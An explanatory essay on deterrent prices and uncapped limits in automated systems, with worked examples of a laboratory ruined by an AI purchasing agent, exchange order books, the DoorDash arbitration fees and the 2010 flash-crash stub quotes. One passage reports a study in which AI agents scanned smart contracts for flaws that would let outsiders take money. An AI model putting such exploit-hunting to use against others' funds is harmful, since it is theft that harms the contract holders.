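# Deterrent prices and limits in automated systems, and how AI agents can make them binding

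## What a deterrent price is and how software makes it an offer

A deterrent price is one that someone sets as a refusal, expecting nobody to pay it. Similarly, a deterrent limit is a penalty, quota or spending cap so extreme that its author expects nobody to reach it. Both cause little trouble as long as a person can step in before anyone acts on them. Software that accepts orders automatically removes that person, which turns the price into an offer. An AI agent (an AI model that takes actions, such as buying or negotiating, on someone's behalf) can then accept it immediately, in any quantity, even when nobody is watching.

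Suppose a testing laboratory takes orders through software. Its manager dislikes rush work and sets a price of $5,000 a sample for next-day results. Because the manager is sure that nobody will pay this, the terms promise customers a refund plus $5,000 for every late result and don't limit how many samples they can order. The laboratory can run 20 rush samples a day, and one night an AI purchasing agent orders 300.

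The agent's owner pays $1.5 million up front. The laboratory delivers 20 results on time and keeps $100,000 for them. The other 280 are late, so it refunds the $1.4 million it took for those and pays another $1.4 million in compensation. Its net loss is $1.3 million before running costs. For any order of *n* samples above 20, the laboratory ends up with $5,000 × (40 − *n*), so it breaks even at 40 samples and loses another $5,000 on each one after that. A higher price would have increased its earnings only on the 20 on-time results, because it refunds the price of every late one. The price would have had to reach $70,000 a sample for those 20 to cover the compensation on the rest.

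The manager used the $5,000 price both to refuse work and to keep orders within the laboratory's capacity. The price stopped working as a refusal when a customer was willing to pay it, and it never worked as a capacity limit because it didn't depend on how many samples the laboratory could run.

Real services already look much like this. Ginkgo, a biotechnology company, publishes a price list for laboratory work, on which one protein test costs $199 a sample and takes up to three weeks. The list has a section headed "How to Order (for AI Agents)", which gives the software calls for listing services and submitting an order. Adaptyv, which runs an automated laboratory for testing protein designs, accepts sequences from both human designers and AI agents. Shao (2026), in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*, reported that companies using Amazon's software marketplace can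 now give an agent a budget and rules and let it choose what to buy. Whether such a service runs the imaginary laboratory's risk depends largely on whether a person confirms each order before it becomes binding.

### What a deterrent price is not

A reservation price is the most a buyer would willingly pay or the least a seller would willingly take. A deterrent price can be better than the reservation price for the party quoting it. *Go Away Pricing*, an entry on the website Changing Minds, describes a garage that quotes five times its normal price to strangers who demand same-day service. Occasionally a stranger accepts, and the mechanics rearrange their jobs and work late. The garage doesn't expect these sales, but it is willing to make them at that price.

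The laboratory's $5,000 may also be above the manager's reservation price for one rush sample, or for twenty. The twenty-first has no reservation price, because the laboratory refunds whatever the customer pays and adds $5,000. Working out a reservation price requires estimating the cost of performing, a step that people who set deterrent prices tend to skip because they have already decided that nobody will accept.

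A placeholder value is a number, such as a zero or a row of nines, that somebody enters because a form or a program will not accept an empty field. That person may not think of it as a price. Unlike a deterrent price, it does not rest on a forecast about other people that could turn out wrong. In practice, some prices fall between the two. One example is stub quotes, which the US stock-market regulator, the SEC (2010), described as quotes so far from the market that nobody means them to trade. The "deep prices" that the trading firm B2C2's program used when it had too little data may be another.

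A deterrent price is hardest to distinguish from a commitment that someone makes binding on purpose. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, which became chapter 2 of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), argued that a negotiator can gain from a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. Announcing a limit of $16,000 achieves little, because the seller knows that the buyer would rather pay more than lose the house. But if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and forfeits $5,000 by paying anything above $16,000, a price of $16,001 would cost the buyer $21,001. That is more than the house is worth, so the seller can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled continually seeing such ideas used during five years of foreign-aid and military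 negotiations.

The tactic works only if the other side can see the commitment; otherwise, Schelling wrote, it is a "needless surrender of flexibility". The person using it must also arrange the opponent's incentives before leaving them the final decision. The laboratory's manager left the final decision with the customer without first arranging the customer's incentives, so the result was as binding as Schelling's bet but gave no bargaining advantage.

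Schelling's remarks on threats explain why deterrent prices are so tempting to quote, and also where the reasoning behind them fails. He observed that no threat is too large to work as a deterrent, unless it is so large that nobody believes it, because a successful threat never has to be carried out. An extravagant price seems safe to quote for the same reason, since the seller expects nobody to accept it. Schelling added that the more certain the threatener is to act, the less likely it is that he will have to. That holds because the threatened party dreads the act. A customer does not dread delivery, so certainty that the seller will perform makes a deterrent price more attractive to accept. A buyer who knew that the laboratory's capacity was 20 a day would see that each late result returns $10,000 on $5,000 paid, and that an order for 300 yields a cash gain of $1.3 million, all of it at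 the laboratory's expense.

### How the number becomes a commitment

The same $5,000 price, written on a card beside a clerk's telephone, would probably have done no harm. Software changes its effect because the offer stays open, executes automatically, and is within reach of anyone who wants to accept it.

A standing offer is one that another party can accept without further consent from whoever made it. The laboratory's price stays posted overnight, over holidays and after the manager has forgotten it. When a clerk handles orders, a listed price is often only an invitation to treat, which the University of Montpellier's *Agreement (Offer and Acceptance)* defines as "a preliminary statement expressing a willingness to receive offers". The customer then makes the offer by telephoning, and the clerk can still refuse it because the list is out of date or the machines are busy.

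Self-execution means that acceptance completes the deal with no human act on the author's side. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking Ltd* (1970) the English Court of Appeal considered a car park with no attendant, where a light turned green and a machine pushed out a ticket. Lord Denning reasoned that the owner makes an offer by holding the machine out as ready to take money, and that the customer accepts by paying. After that the customer "may protest to the machine, even swear at it", to no effect. Denning was concerned with the customer, because the dispute was over small print on the ticket, but the owner is in much the same position, with nobody at the gate to explain that the tariff is a misprint. A clerk taking the laboratory's order would have checked the schedule at around sample 21 and gone to the manager. Sir Gordon Willmer contrasted the machine with earlier cases, in which "a human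 hand" had held out the ticket and the customer could at least in theory decline it. He and the third judge left open exactly when the contract formed, so the analysis of offer and acceptance is Denning's alone.

Reach matters because a deterrent price depends on a guess about who will see it. The garage quotes its price to one stranger at a time, in person. A laboratory clerk might get a handful of enquiries about rush orders a month, mostly from people who find $5,000 absurd, and would notice a new customer asking for 300. An online price is open to anyone who can send an order, including buyers whose needs and budgets the manager never considered. AI agents may widen that group further. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that they might search more easily than people do or know more about what is on offer.

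Clerks can still make mistakes. *Formation of the contract*, a textbook chapter, describes a case in which a clerical error led a university to send an applicant an unconditional offer of a place, and the Court of Appeal held that the applicant could accept it. Even so, a clerk has a chance to notice a mistake with every order.

### How an exchange works

Financial exchanges have combined these properties for decades, and much of what follows uses their terms. Most modern exchanges keep an order book, a list of open buy and sell orders ranked by price. *Queue Imbalance as a One-Tick-Ahead Price Predictor in a Limit Order Book* (Gould and Bonart, 2015) defines an order as "a commitment by its owner" to buy or sell up to a stated quantity at a stated price or better. When an order arrives, a matching program compares it with the orders waiting on the other side and executes a trade immediately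 if the prices are compatible. Otherwise, the order waits in the book until a later order matches it or its owner cancels it. The highest waiting buy price is the bid, the lowest waiting sell price is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread. The party on the other side of a trade is the counterparty.

A limit order is an order to trade only at a stated price or better, so it may never trade. A market order is an order to trade at once at the best price available, whatever that is. An investor can also mark an order "good-til-canceled". The SEC's *Understanding Order Types* explains that such an order lasts until it trades in full or the investor cancels it, though some brokers set a time limit.

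The danger comes from a market order for more shares than are on offer near the market price. Suppose the sell orders for a share are 500 at $3.00, 300 at $3.05 and 200 at $50, the last from an owner who doesn't want to sell. A market order for 1,000 shares takes all of them, starting with the lowest price. The buyer pays $12,415, of which $10,000 goes on the last 200 shares. A limit order at $3.10 would have bought 800 shares for $2,415 and left the order for the remaining 200 waiting. The owner's shares sold without any new action on their part, because $50 became the best price left once the other sell orders were filled.

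A market maker is a firm that keeps both buy and sell quotes open so that others can trade. Börse Frankfurt's glossary entry *Market maker* describes "binding buy and sell prices" and a readiness to act as counterparty at any time. The *Futures Glossary* of the CFTC, the US futures regulator, adds that market makers profit by selling at a higher price than they buy, which compensates them for the risk of holding what others want to sell. A market maker that must quote at all times but doesn't want to trade at a given moment can meet its duty with an extreme quote.

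Every exchange order states a quantity, a safeguard that the laboratory's offer lacked. The reluctant owner above could therefore lose at most 200 shares, while the laboratory set only a price and let its customers choose the quantity.

### Who gets hurt

Sometimes the taker pays an absurd price, as the buyer of those last 200 shares did. Usually such a taker has asked only for the best price available and hasn't looked at what it was. Whoever posted the price makes a windfall if the trade stands, so they have little reason of their own to take such prices down.

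In other cases the author has to perform on ruinous terms, as the laboratory did. Its number was too generous given the rest of the offer, including the compensation clause and the lack of a cap. This kind of loss can grow with every further acceptance, whereas a single buyer's overpayment ends with the order.

In the remaining pattern, a limit that people relied on fails to stop anything. This is harder to see because all the prices may look right. Imagine that the purchasing agent's owner had given it a budget of $2 million, expected no order to come close to that, and so stopped reviewing purchases. The order for 300 samples costs $1.5 million and goes through. The laboratory's compensation leaves this owner richer, but only by luck. The manager made the same mistake when selling, because they trusted the $5,000 price to keep rush work away and never told the software about the capacity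 of 20 a day. The harm in such cases comes from checks that people dropped or never built because a price or budget seemed to make them unnecessary.

### Names and evidence

The subject has no settled name or literature of its own. The nearest name is "go away pricing", though the Changing Minds entry notes that people also use ruder versions. Economists have written much more about reservation prices and deliberate commitment than about commitments people make by accident while trying to say no. Among recent theory, *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026) comes fairly close. It models a seller's software that predicts what a buyer will pay and a buyer's software that works out what the price reveals about the seller, and concludes that efficient trade needs compatible mandates as well as compatible valuations. A mandate is the recorded authority an owner gives an agent, including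 what it may buy and how much it may spend. But the paper deals with personalised pricing and how a seller can prove restraint, rather than with sellers who hope for no sale.

The evidence therefore comes from related areas: financial markets, where automated acceptance has a long record of losses; case law; and a few early experiments with AI agents. One of these experiments, *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), had AI buyers and sellers bargain over 100 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. The sellers knew both the retail price and the estimated wholesale cost. Some sellers accepted less than wholesale cost, and some buyers offered more than retail. This is evidence that agents can fail to hold a sensible price in ordinary haggling, but only indirect evidence about how they respond to a price meant as a refusal. Trading programs are better evidence on that question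 because they have long acted on standing offers with no person in between, though they are a weaker guide to an agent that can read the laboratory's terms and work out that a late result is worth more to its owner than a punctual one.

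## Why cheap searching makes unlikely acceptances likely

An open offer gives other people a free choice. Financial contracts called options sell the same kind of choice. A call option gives its holder the right to buy something at a fixed price, and a put option gives the right to sell at one. Holders use the right only when it suits them, usually at the grantor's expense, so the grantor charges a fee in advance. *Information Effects on the Bid‐Ask Spread* (Copeland and Galai, 1983) applied this idea to market makers. Anyone may buy at a market maker's ask price, which makes it a call, and anyone may sell at the bid price, which makes it a put. The market maker receives no fee for either and has to expect that better-informed traders will use them.

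An option is worth more when the asset's value could change a lot before the option expires. An offer to sell at $50 a share that trades at $3 is a call option that hardly anyone would pay for today, but it would become valuable if news lifted the share to $60 while the owner slept. Copeland and Galai found that the spread widens when a share's returns vary more and narrows when trading is more active. A deterrent price works like a very wide spread. It protects its author well against small errors and ordinary price moves, but not against a mistake in the other terms. The compensation clause gave the laboratory's customers an option that was already profitable on the day the manager posted the price.

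The people who use such an option are not a random sample of customers. Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, called this problem adverse selection. A customer who agrees to a market maker's price may be trading because he knows something the market maker doesn't. They argued that this risk can create a spread even if the market maker has no costs and makes no profit. Market makers lose money to informed traders and recover it from everyone else, such as investors who need cash.

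A deterrent price keeps such ordinary customers away, as intended. The people who still accept it either have an unusual need or have noticed that the terms are wrong. A hospital with an emergency might pay the laboratory $5,000 for one rush sample, and the laboratory would be glad of the order. But it would take 260 such orders, before running costs, to make up for the one order that lost $1.3 million.

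### What it costs to look

Whether anyone notices depends on the cost of looking. Let *p* be the chance that an offer is mispriced, *g* the gain from finding one that is, and *k* the cost of checking. A searcher should check the offer when

*p* × *g* > *k*

Suppose that 1 offer in 1,000 is mispriced and that finding one is worth $5,000, so a check gains $5 on average before costs. A person whose time makes each check cost $20 would lose $15 per check on average, so they have no reason to start. Software that does the same check for $0.10 would earn fifty times its cost on average. Checking breaks even for the person if 1 offer in 250 is mispriced, and for the software if 1 in 50,000 is. Checking 5,000 offers with the software costs $500 and has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one mispriced offer.

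Cheaper searching also makes an author's past experience less reassuring. When a check costs $20 and is worth $5, hardly anyone will have read the terms closely enough to decide whether to accept. If a price has stood for ten years without being accepted, that is mostly evidence that checking was too expensive, rather than that nobody wants the offer at that price. Once the cost of checking falls, those ten years are no longer a guide to whether someone will accept.

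At least one study has measured *k* for AI agents. In a 2025 research project at Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues had agents examine 2,849 recently launched smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold money and pay it out automatically. The agents looked for flaws that would let an outsider take money, and tested everything in simulation. One pass over all the contracts with OpenAI's GPT-5 cost $3,476, or $1.22 a contract, and found flaws worth $3,694 in two of them. That makes *p* about 0.07% and *g* about $1,850, so *p* × *g* is about $1.30 a contract, compared with a *k* of $1.22. At $20 a check, the same search would have cost about $57,000.

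The margin was thin, and $1.22 is about twelve times the $0.10 assumed above. But finding an exploitable fault in a program is harder than reading a price list and its terms, so an ordinary offer probably costs less to check. The experiment doesn't show what lawful buyers would do with a discovery, because taking money through such a flaw is theft, while accepting a posted price is a purchase.

In practice *g* has to allow for every obstacle between noticing a mistake and collecting on it. The laboratory's customer had to advance $1.5 million and trust the laboratory to pay back $2.8 million, which a small business might be unable to do. When many searchers compete, the first to accept may leave nothing for the rest, so each one's chance of success falls. Cheap searching may therefore earn the average searcher very little, but it still shortens the time between the author making a mistake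 and paying for it.

### What the author stands to lose

The author's expected loss is

checks per day × days open × chance that a check ends in acceptance × units taken before a stop × loss per unit

The first three terms multiply to give the expected number of acceptances, and the last two give the damage from each. Suppose the laboratory leaves its offer open for 90 days. In one version, an inattentive clerk gets about three enquiries a month and would let an order reach 60 samples before stopping it. In the other, software takes the orders and AI agents look at the offer 20 times a day. These figures are invented, except for the losses, which follow from the laboratory's terms.

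| Term | Clerk | Software and AI buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per day | 0.1 | 20 |
| Days open | 90 | 90 |
| Chance that a check ends in acceptance | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Samples taken before a stop | 60 | 300 |
| Average loss per sample | $1,667 | $4,333 |
| Expected loss | $900 | $2.34 million |

The expected loss is 2,600 times larger with software. More frequent checks account for a factor of 200, and the larger, costlier order accounts for a factor of 13. The chance that any one visitor accepts is the same in both columns, so the manager could be right in both cases that hardly anyone wants the offer.

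The larger figure includes 1.8 expected acceptances, so it assumes the offer stays up after somebody takes it. If the manager withdraws it after one order, the loss cannot exceed $1.3 million. The chance of at least one acceptance in 1,800 checks is 1 − 0.999^1,800, or about 83%, so the expected loss is about $1.1 million.

An AI counterparty changes the number of checks most directly, because that number depends on *k*. It can also raise the number of units, because ordering 300 samples takes an agent no more effort than ordering three, and it doesn't have to explain the order to a clerk. The chance of acceptance could rise or fall. An agent that reads the compensation clause may see a profit that most people would miss, while one that finds the terms suspicious may ask about them before buying. The author decides how long the offer stays open and mostly controls the loss per unit, although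 a buyer who can choose the quantity can choose the one that costs the author most. These are inferences from the formula, and nobody has yet measured all five terms for a real offer.

### Why a price makes a poor cap

A manager who saw these figures might raise the price. That would make acceptance less likely, but the customer would still decide how much to order. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) shows when this kind of indirect control goes wrong.

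He imagined a planner who wants a producer to make a certain amount of something but knows the producer's costs only roughly. The planner can order a quantity, or name a price and let the producer decide how much to make. If the planner knew everything, the two methods would give the same result. Under uncertainty, an order fixes the amount but may be too large if costs turn out high, while a price leaves the amount uncertain. He gave the example of a rescue operation that needs a particular number of flights. Offering a price per flight would get them from the cheapest operators, but the total could be disastrously low or uselessly high, so he thought it better to order the flights.

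Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a price over a quantity is

Δ = σ²(*B″* + *C″*) / 2*C″*²

Here σ² is the variance of the planner's error about marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. *C″* is the slope of marginal cost, and *B″*, a negative number, is the slope of marginal benefit. When the benefit of another unit falls faster than its cost rises, Δ is negative and ordering a quantity is better.

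The laboratory has this problem the other way round. It can know its own costs, but it has to guess how much customers will want. Let its marginal cost rise by *s* with each further sample, and let customers' willingness to pay fall by *d*. If willingness to pay turns out to be higher than expected by an amount *e*, orders at a fixed price rise by *e*/*d*. The best increase for buyer and seller together is only *e*/(*s* + *d*), because the additional samples cost more and more to produce. A cap allows no increase at all. Comparing the average losses from the two errors gives

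Δ = σ²(*d* − *s*) / 2*d*²

where σ² is now the variance of *e*. A cap does better when *s* is greater than *d*, meaning that the seller's marginal cost is steeper than the demand curve.

The number of orders a fixed price lets through depends heavily on *d*. Suppose customers value rush results at $1,000 more than the manager thought. The laboratory gets two additional orders if willingness to pay falls by $500 with each further sample, but 200 if it falls by only $5.

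The formula includes customers' gains as well as the seller's, and a seller who cares only about profit has even more reason to control quantity. Setting a fixed price brings in the same expected revenue as selling the same average quantity every day at the market-clearing price. But the fixed price adds *s*σ²/2*d*² to expected costs, because the extra sales on busy days raise costs by more than the lower sales on quiet days reduce them. This is true whenever marginal cost rises with quantity, however steep the demand curve is.

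At the laboratory, both slopes favor a cap. The first 20 rush samples each day cost only what it takes to run them, but every sample after that costs $10,000 in refund and compensation, so the marginal cost curve is almost vertical there. A customer who wants the compensation will buy any number of samples at $5,000 each, so the demand curve is almost flat. Weitzman warned that when the other side's response is nearly flat, the smallest miscalculation produces much more or much less than the planner intended. His formula assumes small errors and straight lines, so it can't put a dollar figure on a jump this abrupt, but it clearly favors a limit of 20 a day.

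He also found that the choice matters little when the response is very steep, because a price and an order then produce about the same quantity. The laboratory may once have had customers like that, a few regular clients with one or two urgent samples each, who would have ordered about the same number at almost any price. The manager could easily have believed that the price was keeping the volume low.

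Prices have an advantage when there are many independent participants. In Weitzman's model, a price moves production to whichever firms turn out to be cheapest. In the laboratory's case, it would give scarce rush slots to the customers who value them most, whereas a cap alone would give them to whoever ordered first. This advantage shrinks as the participants become more alike, and if their costs move together perfectly, the planner is in effect dealing with a single firm. Buyers who rely on the same AI model could also reduce the advantage, because they might all find the same flaw in the same week. A seller can still combine the two, using a price to allocate the slots and a cap to limit their number.

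### Fines, filing fees and friction

If this account is right, there should be cases where people held back because acting was awkward or laborious, then acted once that changed, even though the price was no more attractive. The best-known candidate comes from *A Fine is a Price*, in which Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied 10 private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four o'clock, and their contracts didn't mention what would happen if a parent came late. After four weeks of observation, six centres picked at random announced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child whose parents came at least 10 minutes late. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17.

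In the six centres with the fine, late arrivals rose from an average of about 8 a week per centre beforehand to about 16 while the fine applied and about 19 after it ended. In the other four, the averages for the same periods were about 10, 9 and 8.

Gneezy and Rustichini suggested that parents may have worried that repeated lateness would have some serious consequence, such as losing the child's place, until the fine led them to think 10 shekels was the worst they would face. They also suggested that parents may have seen the teacher's waiting as a favour they shouldn't abuse, and then, once there was a fine, as a service they could buy. In both accounts, the fine removed a reason to be on time that had nothing to do with money. Ending the fine didn't restore that reason, at least within four weeks.

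The fine was small, though, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would deter people. They found that a price weakened an unstated restraint, which is different from finding that people accept an extreme price.

Critics have also questioned the data. The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein, in criticism quoted by Econlib in 2005, wrote that nobody had checked the accuracy of the research assistants' records and that he "was not allowed to talk with the teachers". Nick Brown, whose objections appear in the blog post *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024), found it odd that the number of children at each centre seemed never to change in 20 weeks. A commenter replied that the paper gives only one figure per centre, which might just be enrolment. Another pointed to an unpublished second experiment in which the original researchers tried to address Rubinstein's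 complaints about measurement.

Later evidence suggests the effect is conditional. In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) paid people to accept a task and then let them quit, though quitting left a partner with more work. Average performance was the same whether quitting was free, carried a small fine or carried a fine in proportion to the harm, because fines made the more cooperative participants less likely to do the work and the more selfish ones more likely to. When the fine went to the experimenter instead of the partner, the cooperative participants complied more, which supports the idea that paying the injured party makes a penalty feel like a purchase. *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection* (Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote, 2001), a study that included Israel, found that drivers ran far fewer red lights when the fine rose.

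So the day-care result may be real but not general. An AI agent told to get its owner the best deal probably resembles the selfish participants more than the cooperative ones. It has no embarrassment for a fine to remove. It will respond to the size of the fine, so the fine has to be set correctly.

The dispute between the delivery company DoorDash and its couriers is closer to the laboratory's problem. In *Order re Motion to Compel Arbitration, Motion to Stay Proceedings* (2020), the federal judge William Alsup described a contract that required couriers to take disputes to private arbitration individually and barred them from suing as a group. Under the arbitration body's rules, a courier paid $300 to file a claim and DoorDash paid $1,900. The contract therefore committed DoorDash to paying $1,900 for each courier who filed, with no limit on how many could.

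For a courier acting alone, learning how to bring a claim and paying $300 would often not have been worth the trouble. A law firm could do most of that work once and reuse it. In August and September 2019, one firm filed demands for 6,250 couriers who said that DoorDash should have classed them as employees. DoorDash refused to pay its share of the fees, which came to nearly $12 million, and the arbitration body closed the files.

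The couriers went to court, and Alsup ordered DoorDash to begin arbitration with the 5,010 who had sworn to accepting the agreement. He turned down another 869 for lack of adequate proof. Bloomberg Law's *DoorDash Got Its Arbitration Wish, Costing Millions Upfront* (2020) put the cost of starting those cases at nearly $10 million. "No doubt, DoorDash never expected that so many would actually seek arbitration," Alsup wrote. He was inferring this, as the order cites no evidence of what the company had forecast. By then DoorDash had begun asking couriers to accept a new agreement naming a different arbitration body. DoorDash's lawyers had commented on that body's draft rules for mass claims.

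The $1,900 fee was the same for the first claim as for the last. The main change was that one organisation made filing easy for thousands of people at once. No AI was involved, but the case shows that a promise can remain affordable for as long as accepting it is a nuisance, and that whoever made it may discover the missing cap only when they have to pay. In the formula, the number of units rose to 6,250, and the company tried to impose a stop by refusing to pay, which failed for most of them.

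### Profitable acceptances and agents that ask

Some deterrent prices pose no danger to whoever sets them. The garage and the owner who asked $50 for a $3 share profit on every unit they sell, so more searching brings them more profit. The laboratory's terms were also fine for the small orders that the manager had in mind, but they caused trouble at the largest order that the software would accept.

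An agent may also notice an obvious mistake and ask about it. Older trading programs generally couldn't, but an AI model that reads the laboratory's terms could well conclude that nobody meant to offer customers unlimited payments for late results. Suppose nine in ten of the agents that would have placed the order send a question instead. If the manager reads the first question and corrects the terms, the chance of a ruinous order over the 90 days falls from about 83% to about 8%. If nobody reads the questions, the agents that don't ask can still place the order. The expected loss is then $234,000, a tenth of the original figure but still 260 times what the laboratory risked with an inattentive clerk. Much also depends on the agents' instructions, because an owner who sends an agent to look for mistakes won't want it to warn the people who made them.

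## Stub quotes in the flash crash of 6 May 2010

During the flash crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. Some shares sold for one cent and others for $100,000. Those prices came from stub quotes, which market makers had posted to avoid trading. Most of the orders that reached the stub quotes probably came from people and programs that had never checked the price, unlike the laboratory's customer in the earlier example, who accepts a bad offer after reading the terms and seeing a profit.

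### Why market makers quoted one cent

Stub quotes existed because market makers had to post both buy and sell quotes even when they didn't want to trade, and the rules didn't say how close to the market those quotes had to be. When the SEC ended the practice, it explained that a firm could nominally comply by bidding a penny or asking $100,000. The CFTC and SEC staff's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) states that such a quote effectively shows that the market maker has pulled out.

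Until November 2007, Nasdaq required quotes to be "reasonably related" to the best current prices, according to *Dealers and Changing Obligations* (Egginton, Van Ness and Van Ness, 2016). Nasdaq then relaxed the rule, allowing stub quoting.

Another exchange, NYSE Arca, had a built-in order type for stub quotes. The SEC's *Order Granting Accelerated Approval to Proposed Rule Changes* (2010) describes this "standard Q" order, which bid $0.01 and offered to sell at twice the previous day's closing price. A share that had closed at $40 would be offered at $80. A related order type could refill automatically after a trade, with the new bid $10 below the original one but never below a cent. A market maker whose $9 bid traded could therefore end up bidding one cent without having chosen that price.

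A stub bid looked safe because a firm that bids $0.01 for 1,000 shares can lose at most $10. The bid also trades only after every better bid has gone, so on an ordinary day it does not trade. But each firm that retreated to a stub was relying on others to keep better bids in place, and all of them were watching the same prices fall.

### How the buyers disappeared

Markets were already falling that day because of the European debt crisis, and by 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5%. Waiting buy orders had also shrunk for the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. They fell from $6 billion in the morning to about $2.65 billion, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, which summarises the staff's final report of September 2010.

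At 2:32 a mutual-fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, apparently to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The company had made a sale at least that large within the previous year, but that time it combined manual and automated selling over five hours. This sale took about 20 minutes.

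The 9% figure restrained the program only while volume stayed low. If 20,000 contracts trade in one minute, such a program sells 1,800 in the next. If volume rises to 100,000, it sells 9,000, even when the extra trading is the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. Much of the trading that afternoon was of this kind. In about 15 seconds, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, traded over 27,000 contracts and added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The price fell 1.7% in those seconds, and waiting buy orders shrank to $58 million.

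At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds, and buyers returned. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) found that the price fell 5.1% in the 13 minutes before the pause and rose 6.4% in the 23 minutes after it.

Individual shares had no such pause across all exchanges, and their steepest falls came later. Many trading firms' systems had shut down automatically when prices moved too far. Staff then had to judge whether the price data were wrong, how much more risk the firm could bear, and whether the exchanges might later cancel its trades. Some firms widened their quotes and others stopped bidding. A few went back to trading by hand, which limited them to a small number of securities.

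Meanwhile, trading firms sent the exchanges some small investors' sell orders that they would normally have filled themselves, and these orders competed for the few remaining bids. Many of these investors had placed stop-loss orders, which in their basic form become market orders to sell once the share falls to a chosen price. Each sale can push the price down to the next investor's stop, which triggers another sale. In May, CFTC and SEC staff treated this chain reaction as a hypothesis. By September, they reported that many retail stop-loss orders had met reduced buying interest and driven prices down further.

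Order routing between exchanges may have made this worse. Shortly before 2:40, two exchanges stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca, as they were entitled to do when its replies repeatedly took more than a second. The New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading in shares that were moving sharply, and some orders were sent elsewhere instead of being held. A market order could therefore run out of buyers on one exchange while there were still bids on another. The staff also recorded the opposite view, that the New York slowdown helped by giving buyers time to arrive.

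People still dispute what started the fall. The staff's final report put most weight on the mutual-fund company's sale. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts at each price ahead of slower traders. In a later summary on the LSE's business blog, they added that the selling overwhelmed these firms' limited capacity to hold risky positions. The US government alleged in court that the trader Navinder Sarao had contributed by spoofing, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel. Lofchie's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010* describes a paper by three professors who thought it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash, and who supported the staff's account. The finding about stub quotes doesn't depend on what started the fall, because it rests on the prices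 at which shares traded. Anything that removed the ordinary bids while market orders kept arriving would have had the same result. Kirilenko and colleagues also studied the futures contract, which had no designated market makers and so nobody with a duty to quote.

### One order at $40 and at one cent

Suppose a share trades at about $40 and an investor sends a market order to sell 1,000 of them. The table shows invented buy orders for the share at two moments that afternoon.

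| Buyers' price | Shares wanted at 2:30 | Shares wanted at 2:46 |
|---|---|---|
| $40.00 | 2,000 | 300 |
| $39.95 | 3,000 | 200 |
| $39.90 | 5,000 | 0 |
| $0.01 (stub quote) | 1,000 | 1,000 |

At 2:30 the whole order trades at $40.00, and the investor receives $40,000. At 2:46 the first 300 shares sell for $12,000 and the next 200 for $7,990. As a market order requires, the matching program then fills the remaining 500 at the market maker's stub quote for a total of $5, so the investor receives $19,995.

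A second investor owns 200 of the shares and has a stop-loss order at $36, intended to limit any loss to about 10%. No trade takes place at or near $36. The stop price determines when the order sells but doesn't set a minimum sale price, so when the first trade at $0.01 triggers the order, it sells all 200 shares to the same stub quote for $2.

Price limits would have protected both investors. With a limit of $39, the first would have sold 500 shares for $19,990 and kept the other 500, which would have been worth about $20,000 again after the recovery. The second could have used a stop-loss limit order, which does not sell below a stated price, but in a lasting crash the shares may not sell at all.

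Financial Planning's *Accenture CFO on Flash Crash* reported that individual shares lost more than 90% of their value in 10 seconds. Pamela Craig, finance chief of the consulting firm Accenture, told the regulators' advisory committee that there was "every reason to expect that this can happen again".

### The 60% line

Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., about 2 billion shares worth $56 billion changed hands. More than 98% of them traded within 10% of their 2:40 prices, so fewer than 40 million traded further away. But CFTC and SEC staff found that about 14% of securities had fallen by 10% or more at their lowest point. A single trade at such a price was enough to put a security in that group.

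More than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, were made at prices more than 60% away from their 2:40 levels. After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, agreed to cancel these trades under their rules for clearly erroneous trades. About 70% of the securities that had fallen far enough for cancellation were exchange-traded funds, which trade like company shares and mostly track a share index. The main indexes had fallen by only a few per cent during those minutes, so a price of one cent for a broad share fund could not have reflected the value of its holdings.

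For a share that stood at $40 at 2:40, the cutoff for cancelling trades was $16. Someone who sold at $15.90 got the share back, while the sale stood for someone who sold at $16.10, who lost $23.90 compared with the earlier price. An investor whose order was filled at a stub quote could therefore end up better off than one whose order was filled at a real but very low bid. FOW reported that the exchanges let many more trades at badly depressed prices stand than they cancelled.

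At 2:45, nobody knew which trades the exchanges would cancel. Many market participants later complained about the 60% threshold and said that the process had not been transparent. The uncertainty had also given firms a reason to stop buying. Suppose a firm bought a $40 share at $15 and resold it at $30, for an apparent profit of $15. If the exchanges cancelled only the purchase, the firm would still owe its customer a share, and buying one at $40 would turn the profit into a $10 loss. Firms told the staff that this risk was one factor in deciding whether to keep trading. In September 2010 the exchanges began testing clearer rules for cancelling erroneous trades.

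### Who gained and who lost

Market makers who posted stub quotes stood to gain from them. In the example above, the market maker pays $7 for 700 shares that are worth $28,000 once the price recovers. The cancellations took away these gains on trades past the 60% line, but buyers who paid $17 or $20 for a $40 share kept theirs.

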